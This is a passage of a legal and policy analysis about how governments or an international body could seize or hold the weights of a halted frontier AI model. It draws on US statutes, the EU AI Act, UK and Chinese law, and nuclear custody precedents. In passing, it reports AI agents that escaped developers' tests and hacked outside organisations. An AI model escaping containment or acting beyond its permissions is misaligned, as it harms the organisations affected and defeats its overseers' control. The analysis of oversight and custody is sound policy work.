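The June order stopped a product within hours, with no judge, published standard or hearing. But the licence requirement did not force Anthropic to show the weights to anyone, delete them or stop its American staff from using them. The government did gain leverage. When the controls ended, Anthropic promised officials earlier access to future models, a dedicated research team and significant computing power for government tests. Kessler told the House committee that other developers now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary testing scheme that President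 Trump had set up on June 2.

### Compulsory orders under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 comes closest to giving the government the power to demand a copy of a model. Section 101 lets the President require a company to accept contracts needed for the national defence and perform them ahead of its other work. It also lets the President allocate "materials, services, and facilities" for the same purpose. The Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, which a model with Astra's hacking skills could threaten.

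On the most favourable reading, the President could order a developer to supply CAISI with a working copy of a halted model and the engineers needed to run it. The President might also be able to use the allocation power to reserve all of the developer's computing clusters for defence work, leaving none for further training. The government would not have to prove that the developer had done anything wrong.

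The main obstacle is that priority orders only put the government ahead of other customers for something a company already supplies. Commerce's own rules let a company reject an order for an item it doesn't supply, and leading developers sell access to their best models, not the weights. A developer could also argue that Congress meant the Act to secure goods for defence programmes, not to regulate dangerous software. Even a successful order would give the government only a copy, because filling its order first doesn't prevent a company from keeping or using its own files. Most of the Act also lapses unless Congress periodically renews it.

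Section 705 separately authorizes the President to obtain information, inspect records and property, and take testimony. In 2023, President Biden used the Act to order developers to report on training runs above 10²⁶ operations, including who held the weights and how they were protected. The order did not require developers to hand over the weights, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A court might accept that weights are a kind of record, but the power exists to help administer the Act and study the country's industrial capacity, and a year of experiments on a model would not clearly serve either purpose.

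Title II of the original Act was much closer to what a custodian needs. It let the President requisition equipment, supplies and materials for the national defence and pay their owners. Congress allowed it to lapse in 1953.

### Emergency powers and secrecy laws

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the President respond to an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad. After declaring a national emergency, the President can block or prohibit the use and transfer of property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest". *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of the legal risks facing AI regulation, argues that emergency powers may be enough to restrict dangerous AI in a true emergency. The most convincing case for using IEEPA would be a foreign government's attempt to steal a halted model. The President could then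 try to freeze the model in place by forbidding the developer to use or move it.

The threat, however, usually comes from the halted model itself, which an American company trained in the United States. Foreigners own shares in some developers, but owning shares in a company is not the same as having an interest in its files. Freezing property also leaves it with its owner. IEEPA allows confiscation only during armed hostilities or after an attack on the United States, and only from the foreign persons, organisations or countries involved, so it does not cover a domestic developer's model.

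Harvard Law Review identifies the Berman Amendment as another difficulty, because it prevents the President from using IEEPA to control "informational materials". Legion LegalTech argued in its lawsuit that a similar protection covered the Anthropic models. The Supreme Court has also become less willing to find large powers in IEEPA's general language. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), it held that the power to regulate imports did not include the power to impose tariffs.

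The Invention Secrecy Act is much narrower. When someone applies for a patent, defence agencies may inspect the application, and if they consider disclosure harmful to national security, the patent office must order the applicant to keep the invention secret. Each order lasts a year and can be renewed. The Act also provides for compensation if the government uses the invention, which suggests that Congress expected such use. Read generously, the Act would let officials suppress publication of a dangerous training method and test it themselves. But a developer can avoid the Act by not applying for a patent, and an application for a training method would not normally contain the weights. Even under a secrecy order, the applicant may go on using the invention in private.

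The Atomic Energy Act gives the government stronger authority, but only in nuclear matters. It defines Restricted Data as all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as enriched uranium, or the use of that material to produce energy. Unless the government has declassified it, such data is secret from the moment it is created, even if its creator is a private citizen with no government contract. If a halted model could reliably produce a workable bomb design, the government could argue that the weights themselves were Restricted Data. The Attorney General could then ask a court to stop the developer from sharing them, and staff without a security clearance could lose access.

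The argument would fail for a model like Astra, whose danger lies in hacking, and there is no general equivalent of Restricted Data for software or biology. Even for a nuclear model, the Act mainly prohibits disclosure and provides no clear procedure for collecting and studying a privately created file. In the government's best-known attempt to use these rules against a publisher, a federal court in 1979 stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government abandoned the case after a newspaper published similar information. A single remaining copy of a model's weights could defeat an injunction in the same way.

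Mark and Scher treat the Act as a precedent for new legislation on AI research, not as an existing source of power over it. The Act is also a useful precedent for custody, because it suggests that Congress can place an entire class of dangerous things under public ownership. In 1946 Congress made the government the owner of the country's fissionable material, and private companies could not own any until Congress changed the law in 1964.

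### Seizure, injunction and receivership

If the government had a valid claim, a court could go further than most of these statutes. Forfeiture is the only remedy discussed here that would make the government the owner. In export cases, prosecutors can sue the property itself. The Justice Department asks the court for a warrant to "arrest" the goods, and the government then executes the warrant. If a developer had wilfully sent weights abroad without a required licence, prosecutors could try to forfeit those weights. If they succeeded, the custodian could later study the weights as government property.

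A developer that halts training when its own rules require it has committed no offence, so forfeiture is hardest to use against the companies that behave best. Courts regularly order the forfeiture of cryptocurrency, so being digital does not in itself protect a model, but seizing one drive would leave any copies on other drives untouched.

An injunction could cover those other copies, at least the ones the developer knows about. A judge can order a company not to run, copy, alter or delete a model, and can punish disobedience as contempt. In urgent cases a judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, for up to 14 days, and extend it once for a similar period. The government must still base its request on a legal right. The most ambitious argument would rely on *In re Debs* (1895), in which the Supreme Court upheld an injunction against a railway strike because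 the government had a general interest in keeping the mails and commerce moving. A modern court would probably want a statute before extending that reasoning to a model on a company's servers.

Receivership looks most like custody. A court appoints an independent person to take charge of disputed property while a case continues. A receiver could take over the passwords, keep the developer's managers away from the model and, with the judge's permission, let CAISI run tests. But the Supreme Court held in *Gordon v. Washington* (1935) that receivership is only a means to some other legitimate end, so the government can't seek a receiver for its own sake. The receiver's usual duty is to preserve the property for whoever wins the case. Experiments that helped decide the case might fit that duty, but an open-ended research programme wouldn't. Congress has avoided such problems for failing banks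 with a statute that lets a public agency become the receiver, but it has passed nothing similar for AI developers.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act could help recover a stolen copy of a model. In extraordinary circumstances, it lets the owner of a trade secret ask a court to seize the material without warning the thief. The court takes custody of the material and must keep any seized storage device off the internet until a hearing, unless both sides agree otherwise. The developer, as the owner, would have to bring the case, so this law suits a cooperative transfer better than a forced one.

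### The steel mills and the need for Congress

Without a suitable statute, a President might claim that the Constitution allows the government to take a dangerous model in an emergency. *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) is the main authority against that claim. In April 1952, during the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike, and President Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The companies' presidents were to manage the mills under government direction.

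The Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. Justice Black's opinion for the Court held that the President's power had to come from an Act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither authorized the seizure. Being commander in chief did not entitle Truman to take private property at home to keep production going. Two statutes did allow the government to take property, including the Defense Production Act, whose requisition title was still in force, but the government admitted that it had not met their conditions.

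Lower courts have relied more on Justice Jackson's separate opinion. Jackson thought presidential power was greatest when Congress had authorised the action and weakest when Congress had forbidden it. If Congress had done neither, the outcome would probably depend on events and practical necessity. An order to take a halted model today would most likely fall into this uncertain middle category. The government's case would be strongest if the model were already spreading or about to be stolen, and much weaker if the developer had sealed the files and voluntarily contacted CAISI. Truman lost even though he could cite a war and a plausible steel shortage.

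Congress could change this in either direction. Several justices gave weight to its decision in 1947 not to give the President a general power to seize plants in labour disputes. If Congress passes the FRONTIER Act with its clause making section 8 the only route for catastrophic-risk orders, a President who seized a model on that ground would be acting against the will of Congress. Pending bills don't have that effect, but they suggest that lawmakers see a gap, as does the House "kill switch" bill that *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported in July.

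One seizure statute that the Court discussed in 1952 is still in force. Under section 18 of the Selective Service Act, the President can place compulsory orders for articles that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear programme, and can take over the plant of a company that refuses to fill them. The government could try to argue that a data centre is a plant and a model is an article. But the President would first have to order the model for military use, which fits poorly with research meant to establish whether anyone should use it.

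Even where a statute looks broad enough, a court may want Congress to have been more specific. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court set out in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear congressional authorisation for decisions of vast economic and political significance. Mark and Scher expect that, under the doctrine, Congress will have to legislate before an agency can run an approval system for AI. The government could reply that taking one model is a far smaller step than regulating an industry, and Justice Kavanaugh has argued that the doctrine should not apply to national security. But models can be the main asset of companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and a judge who doubted that 1950s procurement law covered them could reasonably rely on the doctrine to rule that it did not.

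### Whether weights are speech

If weights are speech, a statute authorising custody would also have to satisfy the First Amendment. The nearest precedents concern computer code. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged rules that required a licence to publish an encryption program. A federal district court and then a panel of the Ninth Circuit sided with him, because programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another. The panel did not extend that reasoning to object code, which gives instructions to a machine. Two other appeals courts, in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) and *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), agreed that code can be expressive but allowed the government to take account of what it does.

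Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write, read and discuss, but not the weights those algorithms produce, which people don't read to learn each other's ideas. They compare a model to a skyscraper, whose architecture can be expressive even though its foundations and lift shafts are purely functional. Rozenshtein (2024) reaches a similar view in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, on the grounds that weights work mainly as instructions for a machine.

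The opposing case is that a language model, unlike a skyscraper, produces sentences. A Lawfare essay argues that language models have a clear claim to be "pure speech", so laws restricting them should face strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test. *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold, 2026) relies on two established rights, the right of Americans to receive information whatever its source and the right to make editorial choices, which the Supreme Court protected in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Barthold argues that a developer makes such choices when it selects training data and decides how a model should behave.

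Another Lawfare essay, *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, replies that a chatbot may express an opinion that its makers and users all reject, which makes the opinion hard to describe as one person's message to another. The essay accepts that some laws about weights could still be unconstitutional. Mark and Scher, however, think the First Amendment probably protects text that people use a model to create, as an extension of their own speech.

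Mark and Scher are probably right about weights themselves, but no court has settled the question, and much would depend on what the government did. Requiring the developer to deposit a copy would not stop anyone from speaking. Barthold's argument is strongest against an order to switch off a public model, as in June, because that would cut off millions of listeners. A halted model that was never released has no public audience, but exclusive custody would still prevent the developer from ever publishing or using it. A judge who thought weights were speech would ask whether a deposited copy and a ban on dangerous uses could have achieved the same result.

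Courts presume that a direct ban on publication is unconstitutional, and the government can overcome the presumption only by showing something like a direct, immediate and irreparable danger. Mark and Scher expect judges to treat a licensing system for models more leniently if it has proper safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly and bear the burden of proof, with prompt review by a judge. The June order had no such safeguards. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026), Vagle writes that it is unclear whether weights are speech but would build First Amendment protections into any licensing system either way.

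A developer can also invoke the First Amendment without proving that weights are speech if it can show that officials acted to punish its opinions. In August 2026, federal judge Rita Lin struck down the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, writing that national security was not "a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics" (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). A company in open conflict with the administration could bring the same challenge against a custody order, however dangerous its model was.

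## Legal authority in other countries and for an international body

The European Union can order a developer to give officials access to a model's weights, a written power that the United States lacks. UK law contains no such power in normal times, but it lets ministers confiscate property in an emergency. The Chinese government can usually get a laboratory to comply without seizing anything. All three would struggle to take exclusive custody of a model that an American company had trained and stored in the United States.

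| Authority | Stop use | Obtain a copy | Exclude the developer | Carry out research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | On the EU market, but probably not in training | Perhaps, through an order for access to the weights | No | Yes, to check compliance or investigate systemic risk |
| Ordinary UK law | No general power | With consent | No | With consent |
| UK emergency regulations | Yes, for up to 30 days at a time | Yes, from a developer within reach of UK courts | Yes, by confiscation | Yes, while the regulations last |
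| Chinese law and administrative pressure | Yes | Yes, through a demand for data | In practice, and by requisition in an emergency | Yes, probably with the laboratory's help |

### What the EU can demand

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, and adds stricter duties for those that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk if training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the two US bills. The European Commission's AI Office began enforcing these rules on August 2, 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

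Three articles of the Act matter for custody. *Article 91* (European Commission) allows the Commission to request documents and information from a developer. *Article 92* (European Commission) allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself if the documents don't settle whether the developer has complied, or to investigate a systemic risk. *Article 93* (European Commission) allows the Commission to ask the developer to reduce a serious risk that the evaluation found, and to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These are worded as requests, but a developer that ignores them risks a fine of up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

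Article 92 mentions source code but not weights. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect in August, specifies that access may include the weights, the computers that host the model, and the means to inspect and change the system while it runs. Officials can ask for everything the developer's own employees can access, and can make the developer switch off any logs that would reveal what the officials tested. Article 92 allows "further appropriate technical means and tools", so a developer would probably fail if it objected that an implementing regulation cannot enlarge a power that legislators wrote into the Act.

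The Commission could get access to the weights without holding a copy, because its evaluators could work on the developer's servers. The regulation limits access to what suits the aims of the evaluation, so the Commission would need a reason to insist on its own copy, such as a suspicion that the developer was interfering with the tests. It could not keep that copy indefinitely, because Article 78 of the Act requires authorities to delete data once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. This would prevent the Commission from holding a halted model for years in case new research methods appeared.

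The Commission also cannot cut off the developer's access to a model. Withdrawing or recalling a model removes it from the market and from customers, but the developer keeps the files. In urgent cases the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if there is initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. For an unreleased model, this would block its launch in Europe, but training could continue elsewhere. A European government that wanted the only copy would have to use its own national law. France's defence code, for example, lets the cabinet requisition goods and services needed to counter a threat to essential national activities or to the population.

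The AI Office would also need enough people to study the model. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the office's evaluation unit at 36 staff, and Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* gives a similar figure for those working on AI safety. The Commission can appoint outside experts, but it must consider any contracts they had with the developer or a competitor over at least the previous 12 months, and many of the people who know frontier models best have had such contracts.

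### Models that never reached the market

It is doubtful whether any of these powers cover a model halted before release. Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a developer puts a model on the market or into service, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model contains a similar exception. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese technology news site, calls this a structural gap, since the models that escaped from OpenAI's tests in July were internal. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model falls outside the Act because it is kept in-house.

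In *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, a legal commentary, Pistillo (2025) considers the question open but interprets the Act as covering a general-purpose model once the developer builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service, even if only the developer's own staff use it, provided the system or its output is used in the EU. On this reading, a model that only researchers had tested would remain exempt.

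Developers often start using a model internally before they finish training it. Pistillo cites Anthropic's account that its staff were already using several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 during late-stage training. If a trigger halted a model at that point, the Commission could argue that the developer had put at least the earlier checkpoints into service. Its case would be much weaker if the trigger came before staff began using the model.

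Article 52 offers another argument for a wider reading. It requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the 10²⁵ threshold, which can happen before training ends. Legislators who wanted this early warning presumably expected officials to act on it. But a duty to notify is a much lighter burden than a duty to hand over the weights, and a court might not infer the second from the first. If the narrow reading prevails, the Commission has no authority over a model that its developer halts and never releases.

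The Commission has so far avoided putting this to a court. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On September 11 its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) describes this as the first public mention of a recall in connection with specific incidents. A month later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the AI Office found them insufficient and asked,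 among other things, whether the companies run their models in environments the models can't break out of.

By late November the Commission had asked both companies for still more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which campaigners and researchers urged EU leaders to enforce the Act fully, including through evaluations, market removal and fines. The Commission's legal position is also safest when it asks about an incident. The escaped agents affected real organisations, so the developer can't easily describe the incident as research confined to a laboratory. The Commission would have a harder case if a model had been halted because of a test result and nothing had escaped.

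### The UK: no power, or a great deal of it

AISI, the UK's AI testing institute, is part of a government department and has no statutory powers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that it cannot compel a company to share a model and depends on the laboratories' goodwill. In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in British AI policy in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), including the lack of statutory access to models, the lack of a "power to stop", and weak controls on training and internal use. In practice, AISI has only one of the four powers, which is to do research on a halted model if the developer agrees.

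Ministers have sent mixed signals about changing this. In October, the government proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). On December 6, however, Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that he argued Britain could lose access to technology developed abroad if it made such rules alone. The two positions can coexist, since a government may want the option to inspect a company without requiring every company to be tested. As reported, neither position would give officials possession of a model.

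In an emergency, Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 allows the government to make regulations without first passing a law. These can let it requisition, confiscate or destroy property, with or without compensation. English courts have traditionally refused to treat pure information as property, but ministers could avoid this problem by taking the machines or ordering the company to deliver and delete the files. In theory, the regulations could supply all four powers.

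Ministers can use these powers only if an emergency has happened, is happening or is about to happen, and it threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. The Act defines damage to human welfare by a list that includes loss of life and disruption to money, energy, communications and health services. Ministers must also need to act urgently and be unable to rely on existing law. A model that was attacking the power grid would meet these conditions, but one under seal in a cooperative developer's data centre probably would not, even if its test results were alarming.

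The regulations lapse after 30 days, or sooner if Parliament does not approve them within seven days of receiving them, although ministers can make new ones. Thirty days is too short for a serious study of why a model misbehaved. No government has used Part 2, even during the covid-19 pandemic. It would also be of little use against a developer with no staff or servers in Britain. It would most obviously apply to Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, but DeepMind's American parent company could contest an order to deliver files held in the United States.

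Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 could obstruct a transfer of custody. It lets ministers review and block deals in which someone gains control of a sensitive asset, including software and trade secrets. Ministers could use it to stop a developer from selling a halted model, and conceivably from giving the model to a foreign or international custodian.

### China's levers short of seizure

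Chinese officials have so many ways to influence a laboratory that they rarely need to threaten its ownership. The Cairo Review lists cybersecurity reviews, data rules, model registration, state procurement, partnerships with state-owned companies, control over computing power, and "administrative guidance", which is official instruction that may have no specific statute behind it. These tools could achieve most of what a custodian of a halted model needs. Regulators could block a public launch by refusing to register the model, and state-run computing centres could stop serving the developer. Officials could then suggest that a national laboratory examine the model, and the company would have good reasons to agree.

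China's formal law also gives the state a way to obtain a copy. The Data Security Law of 2021 defines data as any electronic or other record of information, which is broad enough to include weights. Article 35 obliges organisations to cooperate when police or state security agencies collect data to protect national security, provided the agencies follow strict approval procedures. The Civil Code separately allows the state to requisition property for urgent needs such as disaster relief, but the state must return the property after use and pay compensation. This is closer to temporary custody than to nationalisation. It is unclear whether a court would treat a file as property that can be requisitioned, and the company would be unlikely to take the question to court.

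China's main regulation on generative AI, the interim measures of 2023, has a gap much like the EU's. It does not apply to organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the public in China. An unreleased model would therefore fall outside the registration system, and the state would have to rely on its security laws or on informal pressure.

The Cairo Review essay describes circumstances in which Beijing might go further and nationalise a laboratory. These include a serious cyber or biological incident, a military crisis, an indispensable laboratory that resists guidance, and evidence that an American company has crossed a dangerous threshold while China still depends on private firms whose interests diverge from the state's. A halt could accompany more than one of these. According to the essay, tighter licensing, compulsory government access and direct instructions would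 still come before any formal seizure.

That assessment is informed commentary, and there is no public case of Chinese officials taking a halted model by any route. The informality would be a problem for other countries, because a foreign government can read a custody statute and ask whether the custodian is obeying it, but cannot check an unpublished instruction from an official to a company. If China and the United States each wanted assurance about the other's halted models, they would need an arrangement that both could inspect.

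### International ownership: the plans of 1946

In March 1946 the US State Department published the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which proposed an international Atomic Development Authority. The Authority would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium deposits and run every plant capable of producing material for bombs. Countries could operate less dangerous reactors with fuel the Authority supplied. A committee under Dean Acheson, then Under Secretary of State, drew up the plan with a panel of consultants led by David Lilienthal that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer.

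The consultants rejected a system that relied on inspection alone, because inspectors would have to work out whether each government-run dangerous plant was secretly serving a weapons programme. If only the Authority could run dangerous plants, any other such plant would be a violation, whatever its purpose. The Authority would also research atomic explosives, so that its staff knew at least as much as anyone trying to evade them.

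Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations on June 14, 1946. The Baruch Plan added punishments for violators and barred countries from using their Security Council vetoes to escape them. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stockpile only once the control system was working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs to come first, and would not give up the veto. The UN's Atomic Energy Commission endorsed the American approach in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further without Soviet agreement.

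The consultants' reasoning fits exclusive custody well. If a treaty banned anyone except the custodian from holding a halted model, investigators who found a leftover copy would not have to establish what its holder meant to do with it. The dispute over timing could also recur. The country with the leading laboratories would have the most to hand over and would want to see the controls working first. Its rivals would be reluctant to accept inspections while it still held the models. MIRI's draft treaty already brings back the veto, giving one each to the US and China.

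### A deposit right that nobody used

The Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, contains a weaker version of the same idea. Article XII covers spent reactor fuel, from which chemical plants can extract plutonium. A country may keep what it needs for research or for reactors it has built or is building. To prevent stockpiling, the IAEA may require the country to deposit any surplus with the agency, but it must return the material promptly if the country later needs it for the same peaceful uses.

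The IAEA's right to require countries to deposit nuclear material with it is the closest precedent in international law for the compulsory deposit of a dangerous asset, but the agency has apparently never used it. The right applies to the agency's own projects and to arrangements in which countries ask it to apply safeguards. The agency's founders expected it to become a major supplier of nuclear material, which would have created many such projects, but countries bought from one another instead. The standard safeguards agreements that followed the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let inspectors verify where material is but do not require governments to deposit any. An attempt to revive the idea of deposit for plutonium failed in the early 1980s.

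Under the Euratom Treaty of 1957, the European Atomic Energy Community owns the enriched uranium and plutonium that the treaty covers, while the companies that lawfully acquired the material keep the right to use and consume it. Article 80 also allows the Commission to require companies to deposit surplus material. One party can therefore own the material for decades while another holds it. A treaty could likewise make the custodian the owner of a halted model and the developer a licensed holder. Ownership would make it easier to recover a stolen copy through the courts, but it would do little to prevent the theft.

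### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

The IAEA owns a store of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan. It exists to reassure countries that they can run nuclear power stations without building their own enrichment plants, which could also produce material for bombs. A country can buy uranium from the store if political events cut off its fuel supply, it cannot buy elsewhere, and it meets the conditions on safeguards.

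The agency's board approved the bank in December 2010. Donors contributed about $150 million, a third of it from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. In August 2015 the IAEA and Kazakhstan signed a host-state agreement, and two years later they opened a storage building at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Oskemen. Suppliers from France and Kazakhstan filled it at the end of 2019 with about 90 tonnes, enough for one full load of a large reactor. Because Kazakhstan is landlocked, the agency also had to negotiate a transit agreement with Russia.

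The IAEA's uranium bank in Kazakhstan shows that an international organisation can own hazardous material on foreign soil. The IAEA controls who may have the uranium, while the Kazakh plant stores and guards it under Kazakhstan's safety and security rules. But nine years passed between the bank's approval and its first delivery, whereas OpenAI held back its largest training run for a few weeks. If countries began negotiating a custodian only after a halt, it would almost certainly not be ready in time, so they would have to set it up in advance and leave it empty until it was needed.

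### Where the nuclear comparison fails

No measurement at the custodian's site could reveal a copy that the developer secretly kept, because a developer that copies a model before handing it over still delivers every byte. IAEA inspectors can check for missing uranium or plutonium because neither can be copied. They can weigh what enters and leaves a plant and investigate the difference. They treat about 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for someone to make a bomb, and design their checks so that they would probably detect a loss of that size.

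The deposit clause also depends on the idea of a surplus, which doesn't fit model weights. A country that gives up ten kilograms of plutonium has ten kilograms less to misuse, even if it keeps the rest, whereas a developer that deposits a copy of its weights loses nothing as long as it keeps another. For the same reason, a promise to return the deposit is a concession to a country that has given up its material but means little to a developer that kept a copy.

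The fuel bank is also a poor guide to how dangerous a halted model is. Low-enriched uranium cannot be used in a bomb without further enrichment, and a thief would need lorries to take a useful quantity from the Kazakh store, which the guards would notice. A halted model may be able to do harm as soon as someone runs it. It is also irreplaceable, because no other model's behaviour explains the halt, whereas one cylinder of uranium can replace another.

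The nuclear comparison works much better for hardware. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) argues that frontier training is suited to international control because it needs scarce, expensive and conspicuous equipment. By Belfield's count, the nuclear goods that exporting countries control each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies. Inspectors could track chips much as they track centrifuges. Like the chip limits in MIRI's draft treaty, this tracking would make it harder to retrain a residual copy, but would do less to prevent its use.

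The analogy also faces a political objection. The Cairo Review argues that when American AI executives compare their products to nuclear weapons, Chinese officials may hear a statement of US intent. A body modelled too visibly on the IAEA could strengthen the impression that the AI models it holds are weapons.

### Building an international custodian

An international body would first need a treaty defining which halts count, who may order a transfer, what the custodian may do with the model and how members settle disputes. Looser arrangements are possible. Uuk reports that the campaigners who wrote to EU leaders want them to support a Technology Stability Board for AI, which Canada has proposed. Its name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators without a treaty and cannot bind its members. A similar body for AI could agree on triggers and share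 test results, but it could not require anyone to give up a model.

The treaty would bind governments, not companies, so each member would need a national law that compels developers to deliver their models. British courts do not enforce a treaty against a private party unless Parliament has put it into domestic law. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that some treaty obligations are not enforceable in American courts until Congress passes a law to implement them. Without a national law, a developer could refuse to deliver its model and leave its government in breach of the treaty. The law should cover affiliates and cloud providers, or a developer could move the files to a company the law does not cover. It would also have to override any export controls that might make delivery a crime.

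An international custodian would need legal personality, which is the capacity to own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. The International Court of Justice recognised in 1949 that the United Nations has this capacity under international law, and the IAEA's Statute grants it to the agency in each member's territory. Legal personality also determines who pays when something goes wrong. The International Tin Council, a London-based body that tried to stabilise tin prices, ran out of money in 1985 with debts of hundreds of millions of pounds. The House of Lords later held that its creditors could not sue the member governments, because the council was a separate legal person. Victims of a leak could likewise go uncompensated if the custodian had few assets, unless its members agreed to cover its liabilities.

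An agreement with the host state would cover matters such as land, electricity, network connections, visas for foreign scientists, and which country's safety rules apply. It should also stop the host from taxing or blocking chip shipments. The Kazakh agreement shows that an international body can accept local safety law without giving up ownership. The host would have to guard the perimeter without gaining access to the computers inside, because guards with that access could easily copy the model.

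Immunity protects the custodian from the host country's courts and police. Under the 1959 agreement on the IAEA's privileges, members that have accepted it may not search, requisition, confiscate or expropriate the agency's property. A similar clause would stop a local judge from ordering the custodian to hand over a model, and police from seizing its servers during an investigation. The wording matters, especially in the United States, because a treaty can grant more immunity than international organisations have by default. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the Supreme Court held that they generally have only the same immunity as foreign governments, which does not cover commercial activity.

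The same immunity could leave people without a remedy. After UN peacekeepers introduced cholera to Haiti in 2010, the disease killed about 10,000 people, and a US appeals court ruled in 2016 that the victims could not sue the UN. A custodian that let a model escape could cause harm on that scale in many countries at once. The treaty should therefore create a claims tribunal with a dedicated fund, even though governments will be tempted to leave liability for later. Immunity is also only a legal barrier, so it would not stop a determined host government from cutting off the electricity or sending in soldiers.

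Finally, members would have to agree on how to handle models from countries outside the treaty. They could not oblige non-members to deliver anything, but they could accept voluntary deposits and require anyone in their own territory to surrender copies of a foreign model once the custodian had declared it halted. Because data centres serve customers across borders, this rule might recover some copies, but the original would remain abroad. Belfield's plan offers a stronger incentive, since countries without a certified system of AI regulation could not import advanced chips. The plan doesn't cover custody, but members could add delivery of halted models to the conditions for certification, which would work only while members controlled the supply of chips.

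### Choosing a site

The simplest site is the developer's own country, with foreign inspectors present. The model would not cross a border, so moving it would not require an export licence, and the engineers who built it would be nearby. Foreign scientists who handled the weights might still need licences under US law. The main weakness is that the host could take control of the model. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors at the end of 2002 and restarted its plutonium programme. The inspectors could alert the world but could not remove the material. Other countries may also doubt that the host's intelligence agencies will leave a useful model alone. The Cairo Review reports that Chinese analysts already cite the presence of Anthropic engineers at the National Security Agency as evidence that Washington will put security interests ahead of a company's values.

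A neutral country would be less open to that suspicion. It would need ample electricity, permission to import advanced chips, and defences against the world's best intelligence agencies, a combination that few small states have. Moving the weights there would also create another opportunity for theft. A neutral location does not guarantee independence either. For decades, dozens of governments bought encryption machines from Crypto AG, a Swiss company, without knowing that the CIA and West German intelligence owned it and could read many of their messages. A neutral site would therefore need technical controls that work even if the host or a staff member is working for one side.

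Rival states could instead each host a custodian with the same powers and the same rights for visitors. The official stocks of smallpox virus, one in the United States and one in Russia, follow this pattern. Similarly, the Acheson-Lilienthal report recommended that an international authority spread nuclear plants among countries, so that if one government seized the plants on its soil, others would have plants of their own and time to respond. The IAEA's Statute also requires the agency to avoid concentrating large amounts of its nuclear material in one country or region.

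That reasoning fails if both custodians hold the same model. Dividing a stock of uranium reduces how much any one government can seize, but each copy of a model is complete, so a seizure at either site would give the host government the whole model. Thieves would also have two places to attack. Split-key control, which would make the files unreadable without keys held in both countries, could reduce the danger while the model was in storage, but it would help less once researchers had unlocked the model to run it.

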